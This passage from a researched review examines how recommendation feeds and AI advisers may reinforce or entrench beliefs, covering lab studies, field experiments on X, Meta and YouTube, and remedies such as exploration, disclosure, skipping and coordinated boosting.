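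The network amplified the error because the judgements were noisy. If people answer at random but say "sad" 53% of the time, a system can match the most answers by always choosing "sad". When the researchers trained a network on random labels with this slight tilt, it always chose "sad". When they trained one on accurate labels and switched only 3% of them, it copied the error without enlarging it.

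New participants then judged 300 sets of faces, and after each answer they saw the first network's answer and could change their own. They learned the network's error and applied it to new faces. Beforehand, they had said "sad" 49.9% of the time. During the interaction, their first answers, given before they saw the network's, were "sad" 56.3% of the time, rising to 61.4% by the last block.

A comparison involving only people makes the result more convincing. Participants who studied the first group's answers said "sad" 54.8% of the time, about the same as that group. Those who then interacted with these participants did not become more biased. People who interacted with the network but believed it was a person did become more biased, though less so than those who knew it was a network.

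This experiment did not fully close the loop either. The error passed from one group of people to a network and then to a second group, but the researchers did not retrain the network on the second group's answers to see whether the error grew again. The task was also limited to snap judgements of ambiguous pictures, where people have good reason to defer to a system that seems more reliable. When the AI was accurate, interacting with it improved people's judgements.

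*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models what would happen if the cycle continued indefinitely. In the model, one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps taking her own noisy measurements and telling the adviser her belief. The adviser combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result back. The adviser gives each person's belief a weight of *λ*₁, and each person gives the adviser's belief a weight of *λ*₂. A weight of 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief, and 0 means none.

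The trouble is that everyone treats what they hear as independent evidence. A person's measurements come back to her as part of the adviser's report, and she counts them again. Each round trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by:

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂

If this is 1 or less, the group's estimate converges to the truth. If it is above 1, the group is certain to settle on a false value. With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, it is exactly 1, so slightly more trust would lead the group to a false value. At 1.1, after twenty round trips, a measurement taken at the start counts 6.7 times as much as a new one. The group grows more confident in an estimate that depends mostly on the errors in its first few measurements.

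This is not a stuck belief as defined earlier, because each person's own measurements keep pointing towards the truth, even though they carry too little weight to matter. The result also depends on nobody ever noticing the double counting. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups, and that fact-checking and sources of AI ability that don't depend on users' beliefs counteract the effect.

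They then simulated the cycle with a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which played both the adviser and 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit. Over many rounds of consultation, the simulated people converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. They received no new facts that could have corrected them, and the simulation did not measure changes in real people's beliefs.

The third part of the paper analyzes about 838,000 real ChatGPT conversations from 167,000 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages and looked for sudden changes in its trend when a new version of the model arrived. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, the trend turned downward at all three updates they could examine. Over the longer term, however, variety fell only among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed the most active users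 individually, all six of their measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

People can write about a narrower range of ideas without changing their minds about any of them, so these records don't show that false beliefs took hold. The models are also several generations old. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and propose a randomised experiment in which a browser extension would alter a chatbot's replies for some users but not others.

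## Field studies of whether real feeds change or fix political beliefs

Laboratory experiments show that a filtered selection of information can leave people confidently wrong, but the experiments last minutes or hours and often concern things participants have no stake in. Field studies follow people on platforms they already use, where friends, habits and other news also affect their beliefs.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

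In 2023, X let each user choose between two feeds. In the "For you" feed, an algorithm selected and ordered posts from accounts the user did and didn't follow. The "Following" feed showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this setting to run an experiment without X's help.

The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, and about 85% said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

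Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. The table shows the results for all four groups, but its last row covers only the 2,387 people whose lists of followed accounts the researchers could collect.

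| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thinks investigations of Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

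Switching the algorithm on moved opinions by about 5 to 7 percentage points, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Switching it off moved the index 0.02 in the same direction, which could easily be chance. The switching-off estimate comes from three times as many people and is precise enough to rule out a shift of 0.12 back in the liberal direction.

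Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. The University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, suggests that such identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. The change in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

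A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in chronological feeds and 11% in algorithmic ones. Political activists wrote 22% of the posts in chronological feeds and 27% in algorithmic ones. The algorithm also raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, while the share of liberal posts rose by about one percentage point.

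People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This figure is imprecise because only 599 people ran the extension at that stage.

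### Stuck beliefs or lasting exposure

Gauthier and colleagues think these follows help explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. A user who follows an activist she discovered through the algorithm will keep seeing his posts after she switches it off.

This is lasting exposure, which is not the same as a stuck belief. A stuck belief has to be false, and most of the survey questions, such as whether immigration should be a priority, have no true or false answer. A stuck belief also survives because nothing the holder sees contradicts it, but people who switched the algorithm off saw considerably more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets, and their opinions still didn't change. Those posts may have had little to do with the opinions surveyed, or the users may not have trusted them.

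Follows are probably not the whole explanation either, because only about one in ten long-time users of the algorithmic feed in the study followed any conservative account.

The design is also limited because no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. The conclusion about persistence comes from comparing people new to the algorithmic feed with people already using it. People who had originally chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still matter.

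The four groups in the table fit the idea that the algorithm changes people's opinions once and the change then lasts. Long-time users of the algorithm, people who had just spent seven weeks on it, and people who had just left it all held much the same opinions. Only the people who had stayed on the chronological feed held different ones, but they might have done so anyway, since they differed from the others to begin with.

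A better test would turn the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people, and restore the original list of followed accounts for half of them. If opinions reverted only in that half, the newly followed accounts were sustaining the change. If the new opinions persisted in both halves, the cause would lie in the users themselves or outside the platform.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

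Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues left X's algorithm on and reordered the posts it selected in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Affective polarisation means hostility towards the other party. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details.

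In the summer of 2024, participants installed a browser extension that sent their "For you" feed to a language model as it loaded. The model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of them made up 10.6% of the average participant's feed.

The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then reranked them for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed these posts far down the feed for the treatment group, which saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In another, with 529 people, it added more of them, which raised exposure by 23%. Everyone rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

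| | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.1 | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | −2.5 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Both intervals nearly reach zero, but the estimated effects are in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts affect people's feelings. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. That sounds large partly because the national average changes by less than one point a year.

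Reranking changed feelings towards the other party, but switching feeds did not. One possible reason is that a chronological feed still shows hostile posts by accounts the user already follows, whereas the extension removed nearly all of them from view.

The experiment measured only feelings, and only until the day after it ended, so it can't show whether anyone held a false belief or kept it. It does show that the feelings of people who already used X could still change, since a week of different posts had some effect. Likes, reposts and time on the site did not change significantly, so X could have shifted its users' feelings in either direction without a clear sign in its engagement figures.

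### Twenty-three minutes in a filter bubble

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total.

In three of the experiments, researchers assigned participants a first video, and participants then chose each later one from four recommendations. A slanted system offered three videos from the same side as the last one watched and one from the other side, while a balanced system offered two of each. Someone who picked at random would stay on the same side 75% of the time with the slanted system and 50% with the balanced one. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, according to the Computational Social Science Lab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

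The slanted system changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but it had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed some participants increasingly extreme videos and again found little effect. The assigned first video did influence people with moderate views, so the surveys could detect some changes.

These experiments count against the claim that YouTube's recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people. We can infer less from them about stuck beliefs, because even the slanted system always offered a video from the other side, and most Americans have already heard arguments about guns. Liu and colleagues also note that they couldn't test long-term exposure or effects on small, vulnerable groups. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), adds that such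 experiments can't, in practice, detect effects below a certain size.

### The Meta election studies

Most discussion of these questions before 2026 centred on studies that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American election and published in 2023. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), a review for economists, summarises several of them. In the best known, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, giving some a chronological feed and leaving the rest with the usual algorithm.

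People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw a more mixed range of political views. After three months, the researchers found no detectable difference in political attitudes. A related experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which greatly reduced the political news they saw but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, reducing posts from like-minded people made no difference to attitudes either.

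Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. For part of the study, the "usual" feed in the comparison was therefore an altered one that may have contained less misinformation than normal.

The X experiment suggests another limitation of the study by Guess and colleagues. Their participants were already using Meta's algorithms, so they could measure only the effect of switching them off. On X, switching the algorithm on had an effect, but switching it off did not. The null result on Facebook is therefore compatible with an earlier effect that persisted, but it isn't evidence of one. To test for such an effect, researchers would need to switch the algorithm on for people who had never used it, and few such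 people remain on Facebook.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics can point out that politics takes up very little of most people's attention. Capozza and colleagues cite smartphone data from the 2024 American election campaign, when the median participant saw election-related terms for 21 seconds a day. Someone who sees so little about an election is hardly in a political bubble.

The news people see is often politically mixed. Economists measure this with the isolation index, which is the share of the average conservative's news that comes from conservative outlets minus the same share for the average liberal. If conservatives got 54% of their news from conservative outlets and liberals got 46%, the index would be 0.08, which is roughly the figure for online news in older American data. The index was between 0.17 and 0.25 for Facebook, and well above that for people's face-to-face networks.

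Users' own choices also explain much of the narrowing. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, chronological feeds contained only posts from accounts that users had chosen. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in these feeds for Democrats and 52.4% for Republicans and independents. In algorithmic feeds, the figures were 9.3% and 54.2%. The algorithm thus slightly reduced the gap between the two groups, from 47 percentage points to 45. A ranking system that adds posts from strangers can expose people to things they wouldn't have chosen.

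On YouTube, the evidence against "rabbit holes" that lead to extreme material is fairly strong. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes the researcher Manoel Ribeiro as saying that people who followed recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they typically do. The Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* cites a finding that only 0.4% of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. Liu and colleagues describe another experiment, in which automated accounts copied the viewing histories of real users who watched extreme videos, and the accounts then switched to moderate ones. The recommendations soon became moderate too. If a system adapts this quickly, its model of a user won't stay wrong for long after her behaviour changes.

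People with strong views don't seem to avoid the other side as much as filter bubble theory implies. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) cites a study in which people who read sites carrying white supremacist material were twice as likely as Yahoo! News readers to visit the *New York Times* site within the month.

The most direct evidence against the idea that stuck beliefs are widespread comes from eleven monthly surveys with 15,000 Americans. As Capozza and colleagues report, Charles Angelucci and Andrea Prat showed people a true and a fabricated version of a major political story. Forty-seven percent confidently chose the true version, 3% confidently chose the fabricated one, and the rest were unsure. The main problem may be that people are uninformed, which is easier to remedy than confident error.

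### Where the sceptical evidence is weaker

Most of the isolation figures predate feeds that depend fully on algorithms. Capozza and colleagues note much greater separation in more recent Facebook data, including a group of news sources with an almost entirely conservative audience.

The index also ignores differences between articles from the same outlet. In a study of the 100 most visited American news sites, these differences accounted for about two thirds of the variation in political slant, and differences between outlets accounted for the rest. A conservative and a liberal might both read the *New York Times* but never read the same article. Stray and colleagues add that a reader may reach an opposing article through a dismissive post from someone on her own side, which affects how she interprets it.

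It's also hard to separate users' choices from the algorithm's influence when the algorithm helped shape them. On X, people followed accounts that they might not have found without it. People's choices also don't always reflect what they want. In a Facebook experiment by Luca Braghieri and colleagues, the pages that people followed were more extreme and less reliable than the ones they said they would like to follow. This was partly due to inertia and partly because people misjudged how reliable sources were, which is the same kind of mistake as underrating source B in the earlier example. The experiment is evidence that people hold the kind of false beliefs the theory requires, but it doesn't show that the feed keeps those beliefs from being corrected.

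Outright falsehoods are rare, as sceptics argue. According to the Computational Social Science Lab's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online*, posts by Russian trolls reached up to 126 million Americans before the 2016 election but made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds. However, people can form false beliefs from posts that contain no false statements. Capozza and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccine-sceptical content not flagged by fact-checkers reduced people's intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did, because many more people saw it.

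The survey of true and fabricated stories was about major political news, which people get from many sources. It didn't cover the narrow subjects where stuck beliefs are most plausible.

### What short experiments on individuals can miss

A null result is difficult to interpret if beliefs can become stuck. Suppose researchers move the user who underrates source B to a chronological feed. She doesn't follow B, so she still sees nothing from it and her belief doesn't change. The researchers record no effect, just as they would if her feed had never influenced her. For the same reason, the null results aren't evidence that beliefs do become stuck.

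Stray and colleagues suggest that feeds could matter even though most experiments find small effects, because a feed might have a large effect on a few people, or small effects might build up over years.

Large effects on a few people are easy to miss in an average. If a feed shifted 2% of users by one standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average shift would be 0.02 standard deviations. By the usual formula, an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. The X experiment had fewer than 5,000 people in total, and the Facebook experiment had 23,391.

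The evidence that effects build up is weaker. If the shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X had continued at the same rate, it would have reached about 0.9 within a year. But long-time users of the algorithm had about the same opinions as people who had used it for seven weeks, which suggests that the effect levels off early. This may differ on other platforms or for other kinds of belief. In a longer experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, researchers nudged the recommendation algorithm towards balanced news. People then watched more of it, but their attitudes did not detectably change.

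Experiments on individuals have a further limitation that a larger sample or a longer period would not remove. They change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. Participants' friends still use the normal algorithm and share what they find there, and writers still write posts for the normal audience. If the algorithm affects people mainly through their friends or through what writers produce, the treatment and control groups experience that effect equally, so comparing them does not reveal it.

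### Effects on what gets written

Clementson's November 2026 commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, applies this point to the people who write posts. He argues that ranking by engagement rewards some messages over others, so writers learn what spreads and the posts available to everyone gradually change. This effect could be large even if the effects on individual readers are small. Munger makes a similar argument in his comments on the Meta studies, calling the feedback that audiences give to producers "by far the largest effect" of social media.

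There is good evidence that writers respond to rewards for attracting attention. Capozza and colleagues describe a field experiment at a Kenyan news outlet in which journalists paid per click wrote less local news and more attention-grabbing political stories. In another experiment, German journalists paid to attract attention wrote more negative and emotional headlines. These headlines drew more attention, but readers learned less. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reports that ordinary users, who are not paid, also quickly learn that interesting posts get likes even when they are inaccurate.

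These experiments test how writers respond to rewards, not how a ranking system changes the whole supply of content. A case from Russia comes closer to showing that larger effect. After a new law made news aggregators, such as the popular Yandex News, less likely to feature independent outlets, those outlets began to publish longer articles with longer titles, which were less suited to the aggregators' algorithms. The law may have affected the outlets in other ways, so the algorithms might not be the only reason for the change.

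Competition for attention doesn't always make news worse. When broadband reached Norway and newspapers lost much of their revenue, local papers ran a smaller share of tabloid content and more serious news that readers couldn't easily find elsewhere.

Changes in supply matter for stuck beliefs because they alter the pool of posts itself. In the earlier example, a filter turned an evenly split pool into a feed that was 80% in favour of the false claim about flu vaccines. But if posts against the claim get few responses and their writers lose interest, the pool can also become 80% in favour. A user who then switched to an unfiltered feed or compared feeds with a friend would see nothing wrong. The system can only recommend posts that exist, so it could not correct her by exploring either.

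### Measuring the whole loop

Stray and colleagues propose that researchers measure three variables: what users engage with, what the platform shows them and what they think. A feedback loop requires each one to affect the next. The researchers would measure these instead of asking whether filter bubbles exist, because nearly every study defines filter bubbles differently.

1. What users engage with changes what the platform shows them.
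2. What the platform shows them changes what they think.
3. What they think changes what they engage with.

Researchers have found evidence for each link in the feedback loop. Automated accounts that watch partisan videos receive more of them, cable news slightly changes viewers' votes, and people engage somewhat more with news they agree with. But the effects tend to be small, and the studies measure different things in different places. For example, researchers studying recommendations might classify videos by which politicians' followers share them, while those studying opinions ask people which party they support. Evidence for the separate links therefore doesn't establish that the whole loop occurs.

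Stray and colleagues therefore outline a study that would use the same measures throughout. Their example is a video platform that may be pushing people towards violent extremism. Researchers would score every video for extremity, record how likely each user is to watch at least two minutes of a recommended video, and survey users' sympathy for political violence. They would then run three experiments with real users over perhaps six months. In the first, they would use a browser extension to play extreme videos in the background and see whether the recommendations changed. In the second, they would alter the mix of videos to see whether sympathy for violence changed, though for ethical reasons they might only make the mix less extreme. In the third, they would check whether people whose sympathy had fallen then chose different videos.

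The reranking experiment on X measured all three variables for the same people, which most studies have not done. But it lasted only ten days, and it did not test whether people who felt warmer towards the other party then engaged with different posts and so received a different feed from X.

To study whether beliefs get stuck, researchers would also have to choose a factual claim with a known answer, such as the one about the flu vaccine, and find people who believed the false version. They would then leave everyone's feeds alone for several months and ask repeatedly how sure people were. They would also need to sample the pool of available posts to find out what the feeds left out.

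After that, they could add accurate posts to some people's feeds. The table shows what they might find if a user's false belief lasted through the first stage.

| Why her belief lasted | Contrary evidence in her usual feed | Likely effect of adding accurate posts |
|---|---|---|
| She never saw evidence against it | Little or none | She changes her mind |
| She distrusts the sources of that evidence | Possibly plenty | Little change, or she becomes more certain |
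| She pays no attention to the subject in her feed | Possibly plenty | Little change |

Only in the first row could the feed be preserving the user's belief by leaving out evidence. Researchers could tell the other two cases apart by asking the user which sources she trusts and whether she remembers the posts.

The effect of beliefs on engagement is the hardest link to test because it would be wrong to give people false beliefs, but correcting false beliefs is easier to justify. A nurse could talk to a random half of the participants about the vaccine, away from the platform. If those participants then opened more accurate posts and the system began to show them more of these posts, the study would have traced the whole loop. If they changed their minds but their feeds stayed the same, the system's predictions would still reflect their old beliefs.

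Even this design would not measure changes in what people write. To measure those, a platform would have to use different ranking rules for whole regions or language communities and compare what people in each posted over several years. A browser extension can't do this, because writers would still be competing for the attention of everyone who hadn't installed it.

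## What can dislodge a stuck belief

The user who underrates source B and the system that shows her only source A are in a self-confirming equilibrium. Each side's action is best given what it believes, and those beliefs fit what it observes. To dislodge the user's belief, a remedy has to make one of these two conditions fail.

A stuck belief can be dislodged through exploration, when the user or the system tries an option that they currently estimate to be worse. Better feedback can also help by giving either of them something new to observe, and a different ranking goal changes which choice is best for the system. Users can also change how they respond to recommendations, and the law can require platforms to change their practices.

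### What exploration costs

If the user did read B, she would soon change her mind. Her belief is Beta(2, 3), so after *n* items, 70% of them useful, her estimate would average (2 + 0.7*n*)/(5 + *n*). The estimate would pass 50%, the point at which B is worth reading at all, after three items. It would take more than ten items to pass 60% and overtake A.

But she has no reason to begin, because she expects each item from B to be worth 0.2 less to her than one from A. The system has no incentive to begin either, because it loses a click whenever it shows her an item from B and she skips it.

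Someone who cares about the future might accept a loss now to learn. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain in every future round is worth nine times as much as the same gain once, now. Suppose a single item would reveal B's exact rate. The user thinks there is an 18% chance that B is better than A, and that if it is, the difference is about 0.11 on average. Knowing the rate is then worth about 0.02 a round, or just under 0.18 in total, which is less than the 0.2 she would lose by trying B. In practice one item reveals much less, so she would have to be more patient than this to try B.

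Fudenberg and Levine simulated a learner with the same Beta(2, 3) belief who faced an easier choice between a new option and a safe one. The safe option was worth as much as a 50% chance of success, which is also what skipping is worth to the user here. The new option actually succeeded 60% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.5, the learner never tried the new option. With a factor of 0.9, the learner chose it about half the time, with early rounds weighted more heavily than later ones.

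That average combines learners who give up on the better option with learners who stay with it. The patient learner's best rule was to give up for good as soon as failures outnumbered successes. At a true success rate of 60%, about two thirds of such learners eventually give up, most of them after the first item. At B's rate of 70%, about 43% would give up. A worse first impression can prevent any trial. A learner who began with a Beta(1, 3) prior, an estimate of 25%, never tried an option that succeeded 75% of the time, even with a discount factor of 0.9.

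### Why patience may not be enough

In *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) asked how much a whole population learns this way. In their model, people meet at random to play a game, see only what happens in their own matches, and live for a limited time. Inexperienced newcomers keep arriving, so experiments never stop. If lives are long and people are very patient, behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium, because people have plenty of time to benefit from what they discover.

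Some false beliefs survive even when people are patient enough to experiment. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2005) uses an example from the Code of Hammurabi, under which a man accused of a crime had to leap into the river. His accuser took his house if he sank and was put to death if he escaped. The law relied on the false belief that the guilty are more likely to drown. A ruler could have avoided trials by announcing that lightning strikes criminals, but patient young people would have committed a few crimes, noticed that no lightning came, and stopped believing it.

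The belief about the river is harder to test than the belief about lightning because it is two steps away from normal behaviour instead of one. Someone must first commit a crime, and then only a person who makes a false accusation can find out that the river drowns the innocent as often as the guilty. Crimes are rare because the law deters them, so an accuser who experimented would wait a long time before he could use what he had learned. Even a patient accuser may therefore not bother.

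Reading source B also takes two steps. The system has to show an item that it predicts the user will skip, and she then has to read it despite expecting it to be useless. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives the arithmetic for such cases. Suppose that in round *t* the system shows an item from B with probability 1/*t*, and that the user reads it, if it is shown, with probability 1/*t*. The system shows B about 7.5 times in the first 1,000 rounds and never stops for good, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But the expected number of readings is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65, and she needs about three.

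A permanent link to B beside the feed would remove one of the two steps, because she could try B whenever she was curious. More random exposure would not do this, because she skips what she expects to be useless. The prediction errors that helped listeners in Knight's model would only show her more items that she would skip.

Exposure can fail even when the user reads everything. The distrustful user described earlier became more certain of her mistaken belief with every item she read from B. She needs evidence that does not depend on B's honesty. A friend she trusts could vouch for B, or B could publish things she can check for herself, such as train times or weather forecasts.

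### Asking users what they expect

A survey about items people have seen wouldn't reveal this user's error, since she has seen nothing from B. Asking again a week later would reveal regret, but she doesn't regret reading A.

A platform can look for mistaken beliefs by asking users what they expect, as the MovieLens researchers did when they had people predict how much they would enjoy films they hadn't watched. A feed could ask the user how often she expects an item from B to be useful. She would answer 40%. If B's readers report 70%, her belief may be wrong, which the platform couldn't have learned from clicks alone. Her estimate could still be right for her, because B's readers chose to read it and it may suit them better than it would suit her.

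Users will respond truthfully only if doing so gets them a better feed. *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and Madry, 2022) defines a user as trusting a platform if responding truthfully at every moment is also her best long-term strategy. In one example, a film viewer sometimes wants a silly comedy and sometimes a serious drama. If the platform assumes she has a single taste, it may settle on films that mix the two, which she never wants. It may also drift towards serving only one of her moods, and then her best response is to use it only in that mood.

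If the platform lets a user state her mood, she can click truthfully, and the platform stops recommending the wrong kind of film. The same reasoning applies when the platform asks about her beliefs. If she found that reporting a low opinion of B filled her feed with B, she would soon give a different answer.

### Telling users what the filter removed

A platform could also change what the user observes by disclosing what it left out. The urn experiment suggests that telling her only that her feed is personalised would do little. The platform could instead tell her that it showed her no items from B because it expected her to skip them. She could then stop treating their absence as a judgement on B's quality.

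Readers' ratings would give her some evidence of that quality. If she trusts a stranger's rating a tenth as much as her own experience, she would need just over 100 ratings, 70% of them favourable, to rank B above A. A large platform may have thousands, so she could learn about B without the reading that exploration requires, provided that she believes the ratings and that B's readers are enough like her.

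Where the notice appears may also matter. A line in the feed could work like the reminder that reduced people's errors in Enke's experiment, while a page in the settings menu probably wouldn't.

### When opposing news earns clicks

A platform could also rank items by something other than predicted clicks. If it counted the items that users found useful, it would benefit when the user read B, but it would still gain nothing from showing her B while she skipped it. Bridging produced less consensus than random selection when Burton and colleagues tried it, and there is no obvious way to apply it to a source like B, on which opinion doesn't divide along party lines.

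Wu (2022) argues in *Breaking echo chambers with personalized news* that a platform may not need a new goal, because news that contradicts people's beliefs can get more clicks. In the paper's main example, a reader wants to vote for the more competent of two parties and thinks there is an 80% chance that it is the left-wing one. Half of all news sources lean left and half lean right. Each source always praises its own side's party when that party is more competent, and still praises it three times in four when it isn't. The reader sees a headline but has to click to learn which source it came from.

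A voter who thinks there is an 80% chance that the left is better will vote left after seeing a headline that praises the left, whatever its source, so clicking on it gains her nothing. Wu compares her to a health-conscious person who ignores an article saying that exercise is healthy because she already believes it. A headline that praises the right could change her vote, because it might come from a left-leaning source, which praises the right only when the right is better. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the right is better, and if it is, one in five articles praising it comes from such a source. Clicking therefore has a 4% chance of correcting her vote, which raises her chance of voting for the better party from 80% to 84%. A platform that wants clicks will show her the headline that praises the right.

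Wu cites a study that fits this. About 18% of the political news that people reached through an aggregator came from the opposing side, compared with about 2.5% of what they reached by going directly to news sites.

The incentive to click on the opposing headline shrinks as the reader becomes more confident. If she were 95% sure of the left, a click would improve her chances by only one percentage point, and at 99% by a fifth of a point. If the effort of clicking outweighed any gain smaller than two points, she would click when 80% sure but not when 95% sure. A platform therefore profits least from contradicting the people with the firmest false beliefs.

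The result also reverses when people choose sources in advance. In the same example, a reader expects to vote correctly 85% of the time if she subscribes to a left-leaning source and 80% of the time if she subscribes to a right-leaning one. Wu therefore doesn't extend the argument to social media, where people choose which accounts to follow and those who share news have their own motives.

### Skipping on purpose

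Users can try to protect themselves by consuming less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a user who knows that what she reads affects her. If she clicks on an item, her opinion changes by the same rule as in Rossi and colleagues' model, with weight *α* on her original opinion, *β* on her latest one and the rest on the item.

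If she skips it, only her original opinion *x*₀ and her latest opinion *x*ₖ₋₁ count, and her next opinion is:

*x*ₖ = (*αx*₀ + *βx*ₖ₋₁)/(*α* + *β*)

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.3. A user starts firmly against a proposal, at −1, and the feed keeps offering articles in favour, at +1. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at about +0.14, mildly in favour. If she then starts skipping the articles, each skip halves the distance between her opinion and her starting point, and after three skips she is at −0.86.

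If she gradually stops clicking, her opinion returns to −1, but she also gives up whatever she enjoyed on the platform. A milder policy is to click less only when her opinion has moved further than she is willing to accept. This lets her keep some of the benefit, but she has to notice how far her opinion has moved. A later paper, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), identifies conditions under which people who adjust their consumption in this way do better than passive users.

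Skipping can limit drift because it protects the opinion a user started with, whether or not that opinion was right. Someone who began with a false belief about vaccines would use it to return to that belief.

### Sending the system a signal

Shirali also calculates how far ahead a user has to look before it is worthwhile to steer the system by refusing tempting items. If the item she values is worth *r*ᵦ to her and the tempting one *r*ₐ, and other people's behaviour pulls the system strongly towards the tempting one, she must look ahead by more than this many items:

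*r*ᵦ/(*r*ᵦ − *r*ₐ)

If the two items are worth 5 and 4 to the user, she needs to look five items ahead. If they are worth 5 and 4.8, she needs to look 25 items ahead, so steering is hardest when the better item is only slightly better. The button for showing disinterest lowers this number. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that she watches the tempting video for ten minutes and the other for four, and that pressing the button reduces her payoff by 0.1. With values of 5 and 4, she then needs to look only 3.5 items ahead.

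The formula assumes the user knows which item is better for her. The user who underrates B thinks A is better, so she will never steer towards B, however far ahead she looks.

### Boosting items for other people

People sometimes interact with posts to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had done this or had avoided interacting for the same reason. On TikTok, for example, readers have organised to promote books by marginalised authors.

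Fedorova and colleagues explain why this can work. A system with limited data uses a simplified model of users' tastes, and a small group's tastes may be the first to be left out. The system then recommends popular items that members of the group don't much want. If enough other people interact with a niche item, the system starts to represent the small group's taste and recommends the item to those who would like it. If the boost from these interactions is too strong, however, the system will misclassify the people providing it as members of the small group.

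They tested this with a small language model that learned to recommend books from the records of 85,238 users of the reading site Goodreads. The model did well overall but recommended Edwidge Danticat's new book to only 1 of the 15 test readers who had added it to their shelves. The researchers then altered the training data so that 80% of the readers of popular books appeared to have each added one of ten neglected books to their shelves and logged older books by some of the same authors. After training on the altered data, the model recommended Danticat's book to 14 of the 15. Its overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

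Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of the mainstream audience. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller groups to succeed too, but didn't test any. Participants also have to give time to books they wouldn't otherwise choose, for the benefit of strangers. The platform may gain from the protest, since it counts the extra activity as engagement.

Boosting corrects the system's estimate but doesn't change the reader's belief. The test readers it helped already wanted the books, whereas the user who underrates B would still skip it. Bots can also use boosting, and it works as well for a false claim about vaccines as for a neglected novel.

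### The Digital Services Act

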